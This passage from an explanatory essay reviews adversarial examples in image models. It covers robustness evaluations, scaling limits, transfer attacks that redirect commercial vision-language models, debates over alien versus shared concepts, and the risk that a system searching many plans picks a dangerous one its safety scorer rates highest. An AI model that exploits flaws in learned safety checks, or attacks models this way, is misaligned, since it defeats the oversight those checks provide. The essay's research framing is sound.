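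Reported accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. An attack with no size limit that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" produced an image with catlike features.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then tested the published code with stronger attacks. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures correct a first version of the evaluation, which mistakenly allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The standard attack had done poorly because the defense's random noise and combining rule made the gradient a bad guide to nearby errors. They did not test the versions that added adversarial training, because those models were not public.

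The method alone therefore does not provide the high robustness claimed for it. The catlike pictures still show that large changes can follow visible features even in a network that tiny changes easily fool. Only some of the small perturbations that fooled the network looked like the target class. Humanlike gradients are thus weak evidence of robustness, and a fragile network may still have humanlike features.

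### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

Even the best robust networks make many errors under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would remove them. They trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, using a ten-step attack that made each training step about nine times as expensive. The loss followed

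L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. In the version they used for forecasts, B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

Their best network classified 93.7% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.7% under attack at 8/255, then a record. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed, so the extrapolation could easily be wrong.

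To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The three people averaged about 64% correct, about 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. The researchers judged that the original label no longer fit 727 of the images, which they called invalid, because too few of the four chose that label or chose it confidently. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

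So the attack sometimes turned one object into another, or left no clear object. A network that names the new object has not misapplied a concept. If people could correctly classify all the images that did not fool the network, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The match may be partly a coincidence. The images were made to fool the network, not people, the panel was tiny and knew the purpose of the study, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people misread some of the originals. The panel could still recognize the original object in the other 1,902 images, about 19% of the test set, so people would not make most of the network's errors.

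### Whether humanlike models are more robust

If fragility came mainly from unhumanlike features, models that resemble human vision more closely should be more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2026) tested this on 144 image models, using 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model with brain recordings, some compare it with people's answers, and some measure its accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures. For each group of benchmarks, the table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under attack the average score explained.

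| Benchmarks | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on difficult pictures | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The strongest relation, 19.4%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 and comes from benchmarks that mostly measure accuracy, not likeness to people. Similarity to human behaviour correlated only weakly with robustness at the smallest perturbation budget (about 0.24) and practically not at all at 1/255.

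Scores on some individual benchmarks were more closely related to robustness. Models that responded to texture more like the visual cortex, or that relied on shape when shape and texture conflicted, tended to be more robust. With 105 benchmarks, some would correlate with robustness by chance, but the preference for shape fits the other evidence about robust networks. Hoak and colleagues also found that robust models had similar profiles across the benchmarks, while fragile models varied widely. Similar training could explain this, since robust networks can resemble each other much more than they resemble a macaque's brain.

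These results are evidence against a simple rule that humanlike vision makes models robust. They are weaker evidence about what robust training does to a particular model, because the 144 models also differ in design, data and accuracy. Comparing the same kind of network with and without adversarial training is more informative. Feather and colleagues did this using metamers, and the adversarially trained versions were closer to human vision.

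### Frontier models

The attacks on commercial models give some indirect evidence that frontier developers don't train for this kind of robustness. Perturbations computed on an ordinary CLIP encoder hardly affected LLaVA once it had a robust encoder. But in their August 2026 test, Jia and colleagues used perturbations made on ordinary open models and redirected all five commercial models more than half the time.

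These results are what one would expect if the companies did little or no such training, but they don't prove it. Jia and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, twice the largest in the LLaVA tests, and searched for perturbations using five models at once. A company could have trained its model against smaller perturbations and still get these results. The low success rates on the GPT-6 models at 4/255 would fit that explanation, but also an encoder that happens to differ from the public ones. A company could distinguish between these explanations by running white-box tests on its own model.

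## Arguments from adversarial vulnerability to alien or shared concepts

Robust training can make a model much harder to fool with little loss in the quality of its descriptions, but some writers still take the original vulnerability as a sign that AI models use concepts foreign to people. The essay *Reasons not to trust AI* calls adversarial inputs a primary piece of evidence for "alien concepts". If that is right, people would have reason to distrust an AI system's grasp of "harm" or "consent" as well as "elephant".

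### From different verdicts to different concepts

For an elephant, the argument runs as follows.

1. A small optimized change to a photograph of an elephant makes a model answer "clock", while people still answer "elephant".
2. So the model and people give different verdicts on some images.
3. Observers who give different verdicts on an image judge it by different features.
4. Observers who judge by different features have different concepts.
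5. So the model's concept of an elephant is alien to people.

Nobody disputes that the verdicts differ. The weight falls on the move from different verdicts to different features, and then to different concepts.

If being fooled by images that don't fool people showed that a model has alien concepts, the same reasoning would apply between networks. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one image classifier and left ten others unaffected, so the fooled classifier would have concepts alien to those of ten networks trained for the same task. One could accept this and say that every network has its own alien concepts, but "alien" would then mean little more than "not identical".

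Adversarial images are also a very unusual sample, because attackers search for the ones on which model and person disagree. Fort points out in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* that in high-dimensional spaces something can be extremely rare and still exist in huge numbers. If each pixel value may change by up to 8/255, a small image has about 10^185,000 permitted versions. If only one in 10^1,000 fooled the model, about 10^184,000 would still do so. A gradient search might find one in seconds, even though random testing would almost certainly never reach one.

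Models could still rely partly on features that people don't use, as the experiments with relabelled images suggest classifiers do. But the fact that a model and a person judge an image differently isn't enough to show this.

### Fair comparisons

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that a strange answer need not reflect missing knowledge. Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently know that things fall but lack the motor control to act on that knowledge.

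Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or adapting the task to each. The networks with an imitation eye and the people restricted to a network's labels are examples of the first two approaches. The third approach removed an apparent basic difference in how people and networks recognise small patches of photographs. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapsed when the patch shrank slightly, whereas the accuracy of networks declined gradually on the same patches. The researchers had chosen those patches to suit people. When another team chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply.

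Adversarial images raise similar problems of fairness when people are compared with networks. Some perturbations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary display, so a person sees only the original picture. The attacker can also use the network's gradient to design the perturbation, but has no equivalent for human vision except a rough approximation from robust networks.

The distinction could excuse any failure unless some failures count as missing competence. Firestone accepts that some do. Researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee sign language because its vocal tract was unsuited to speech, but it still failed to learn the grammar. Nine convolutional networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Differences in eyesight or available labels could not explain that result, so Firestone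 treats it as a deep difference between people and those networks.

Vision-language models sometimes show the kind of gap between competence and performance that Firestone describes. For example, they have described a manipulated picture wrongly but could pick it out when asked.

### Useful artefacts

Suppose fair tests confirmed that models respond to patterns people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that such patterns could be artefacts, by-products of processing that may still help with prediction, rather than random noise or real properties of the object. For example, you can use a lens flare to locate the light source, but the flare's shape depends largely on the lens.

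A closer comparison is the overshoot that appears in signal processing when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. A network's internal "deer" signal might contain something similar, which would help the network recognize deer in ordinary photographs but cause errors on perturbed ones.

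Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't see it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and a bird's plumage may contain real contrasts that other birds see easily but people can't.

One of Buckner's proposed tests is to analyse the same data with very different methods, since a pattern they all find is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The transfer of adversarial images between models seems to pass this test, but the models may be similar enough to share the same artefacts. When Li, Wang and colleagues compared more varied kinds of training, the fragile features of classifiers were of little use to networks trained in other ways, which suggests that some of these features are artefacts of training on labels.

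Another test is to change the observer or the equipment and see whether the pattern remains. Medication that stops a migraine aura doesn't change the forest whose flickering light triggered it, so the aura is not a property of the forest. For image models, researchers could photograph the same deer with several cameras and save the images in several file formats. A pattern that appeared in all the images would be a better candidate for a real feature than one that appeared only with a particular camera or format.

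### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Buckner's title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so the observations alone don't favour the ordinary concept. A model trained on photographs has the same problem, because countless concepts of a dog would sort every photograph in its training data the same way but sort other images differently.

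The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect the ordinary concept anyway. John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who proposed it, thinks of an abstraction as a summary that keeps only the details of a thing that help predict its effects elsewhere. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict how the rest of the machine will turn. Since the machine determines which details matter, different learners should arrive at the same summary.

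Wentworth expects enough data to outweigh most differences in how learners start out. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they saw it. He also expects AI systems to develop some unfamiliar concepts, though mostly ones that people could learn. A weaker version of the hypothesis is only that the number of useful concepts is limited and that a capable system will probably find ours among them.

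Some defenders of shared concepts argue that adversarial errors are temporary, because weak models have confused concepts that will come to resemble human ones as the models improve. Attacks on commercial models have so far given little support to this view, since more capable models were not always harder to redirect.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives a probability of roughly 10% to 20% to Eliezer Yudkowsky's opposing view, which is that advanced AI will use concepts utterly unlike ours and that this will end in disaster. In his reply there, Yudkowsky is more moderate about concepts of the physical world, and says he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts tied to action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". He puts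 human values in that last group.

If Yudkowsky is right about this ordering, pictures of dogs and elephants test the hypothesis on the kind of concepts for which it is most likely to hold. A model that shares our concept of a dog might still have no equivalent of our concept of fairness, but a clear failure on "dog" would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### A simple concept in Go

Critics of the hypothesis have a clearer example in the board game Go than in any photograph. A liberty in Go is an empty point next to a connected group of stones, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. In normal play, KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, seemed to have learned the concept of a liberty perfectly. But its evaluations of certain unusual groups were so wrong that much weaker human players could use the errors to beat it.

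The rules of Go define a liberty exactly, so KataGo's concept was wrong, rather than different but equally good. It still matched the real concept almost everywhere. The critics argue that if a corrupted version of a concept is as easy to learn as the concept itself, it makes little sense to call the concept natural. A comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Davis, points out that KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so more practice against strong opponents would not obviously fix the problem.

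One reply is that KataGo could have learned either of two simple ways to count a group's liberties, the empty points around it. The correct way is to count each empty point once. The other is to pass a running total from stone to stone without recording which stones have been visited. Both give the right answer for a line of stones, but if the stones form a ring, the running total can return to its starting stone and include the same liberties again. Rings are rare in normal play, so training would do little to correct the mistake, and the faulty method needs less memory. This is a guess about KataGo's workings, but it shows how a learner could pick up a slightly wrong concept without using any strange features.

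Another reply is that KataGo almost learned the natural concept, and that robust training would bring it closer. This reply weakens the hypothesis to the claim that a capable learner will find something close to the natural concept, rather than the concept itself, and may need help with the rest. A close concept is often enough for describing photographs, but KataGo lost games by relying on one.

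### Whether separate programs share the same bug

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis considers whether adversarial errors are simply the result of sloppy learning, like bugs in a hastily written program that its tests didn't cover. But perturbations often fool several models at once, and even make them give the same wrong answer. Davis thinks it unlikely that separate, hastily written programs would share a bug, and takes this as some evidence that the models use predictive features that people don't.

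A commenter replied that different people often write the same bug when they solve the same programming puzzle. Another pointed out that puzzle-setters may plant traps, and that whether people share a bug depends on what counts as the "same" bug.

The reply seems right. If two classifiers with 1,000 labels made errors at random, they would agree on the wrong label only about one time in a thousand, so frequent agreement must have a common cause. But that cause could be a shared difficulty in the task. Programmers often forget to make a program record which places it has already visited, and KataGo may have learned the same mistake. Transfer is therefore evidence that the models' mistakes are not independent, but it doesn't rule out mistakes they share.

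Davis also describes evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes partly from the learning method. Researchers trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary between the spheres was wrong along most of the axes.

Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. The network assigned a point x to the inner sphere if

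Σ α_i x_i² < 1,

where it had learned the numbers α_i. To be right about every point on both spheres, each α_i must lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. But a random point in many dimensions extends a little way along every axis, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average of the α_i. If the average is within the limits, the network will classify nearly every random point correctly, however wrong the individual values are. An attacker can then pick a point that lies mostly along one bad axis.

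This network used the right information, the squared coordinates, but weighted it slightly wrongly. The points it misclassified lay on the spheres, so they were legitimate examples that random sampling almost never produces. This is a clear case of adversarial errors without alien features, though a toy problem can't show how often the same thing happens with photographs.

### What each explanation predicts

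The main explanations of adversarial images make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms. The last row gives the findings so far.

| Explanation | Transfer between models | Meaning of the perturbation | Effect on people | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive features that people don't use | Common, if models learn the same patterns | It predicts the target class in ordinary photographs | None | Models stop using the patterns and lose some accuracy |
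| Features packed into too few dimensions | Common only if models arrange their features alike | A mixture of mostly unrelated features | No consistent push towards the target | Overlaps between features do less damage |
| Concept regions that are too large | Only where the regions of different models overlap | None needed | None | Regions move away from pictures of other things |
| The freedom that pixels give an attacker | None from this cause alone | None needed | None | It can remove errors but not the attacker's freedom |
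| *Findings* | Common, especially between similar encoders | Some perturbations predict the target class and others don't | A weak push towards the target | Large gains, with a small loss on ordinary pictures at best |

Evidence that perturbations contain information about real classes distinguishes the explanations better than evidence that they transfer between models. A new classifier learned to recognise real deer from perturbations, and neither large regions nor free pixels can explain that result.

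None of the explanations, in its simplest form, predicts that adversarial images would also influence people's judgments. The predictive-features account could explain this if people rely slightly on some of the same patterns, but those patterns would then be less alien than the account first suggested.

The explanations are also compatible. Engstrom and colleagues argue that no single part of the standard training method can be fully responsible for the vulnerability, because networks trained by that method became fairly robust when only the training images were changed.

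### Searching against a learned concept

The question matters for AI risk because a capable system may use a learned concept to choose its actions. Suppose a model scores plans for safety, and one plan in a million is dangerous but gets the highest possible score. If someone asks the model to rate ten ordinary plans, the chance that they include a plan of this kind is about one in 100,000. If a system generates ten million plans and keeps the one with the highest score, about ten will be of this kind and the system will very probably pick one of them, even though the model is just as accurate as in the first case.

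*Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same point about any function that is right on nearly all natural inputs. It also reports a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected that learned functions would always contain "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power went into training. Christiano guessed that robust classification mainly needs larger models and more data, and that adversarial training would then probably work. Davis thinks the perturbations from robust networks, which changed what people saw, favour Christiano's view.

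A commenter doubted that this success would carry over to AI systems that act in the world. Adversarial training needs a definition of what the attacker may do and a correct label for every example. With pictures, researchers can assume that a change within the attacker's limits leaves the label the same. They can't assume this for plans, because changing one word may turn a safe plan into a deadly one. People could label the plans one at a time, but that would be slow, and they might mislabel a clever enough plan.

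A model can be dangerous without alien features. The network that separated the two spheres used the right information and would still fail under a determined search for errors. Whether a model shares our features matters more for how to fix it. If it does, people can hope to correct the concept it already has. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if human concepts have no faithful translation into the model's own terms, even an instruction to protect humans would refer to something else.

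Others reply that a system can use a concept without searching for its weak points. Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that image models make errors that people wouldn't, but may still be reliable enough for real use, including on unfamiliar pictures. He thinks the same might be true of AI systems with alien motives. Image generators produce normal faces, with nostrils in place, because they imitate the faces in their training data. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest is more likely to produce something strange. A system could likewise use its concept of harm to reject bad plans, without searching for the plan that scores best.

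This reply works for systems that stay close to ordinary cases, but companies want AI systems that find solutions nobody has thought of, which means searching among unusual plans. A system trained to imitate can also end up searching. If someone asks a generator for a plan that succeeds a hundred times better than any in its training data, it has no examples to imitate. Commenters under Davis's essay disagreed about whether its answer would be sensible.

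An attacker, rather than the system itself, can also do the search, as with the panda image that GPT-5 labeled a dog.
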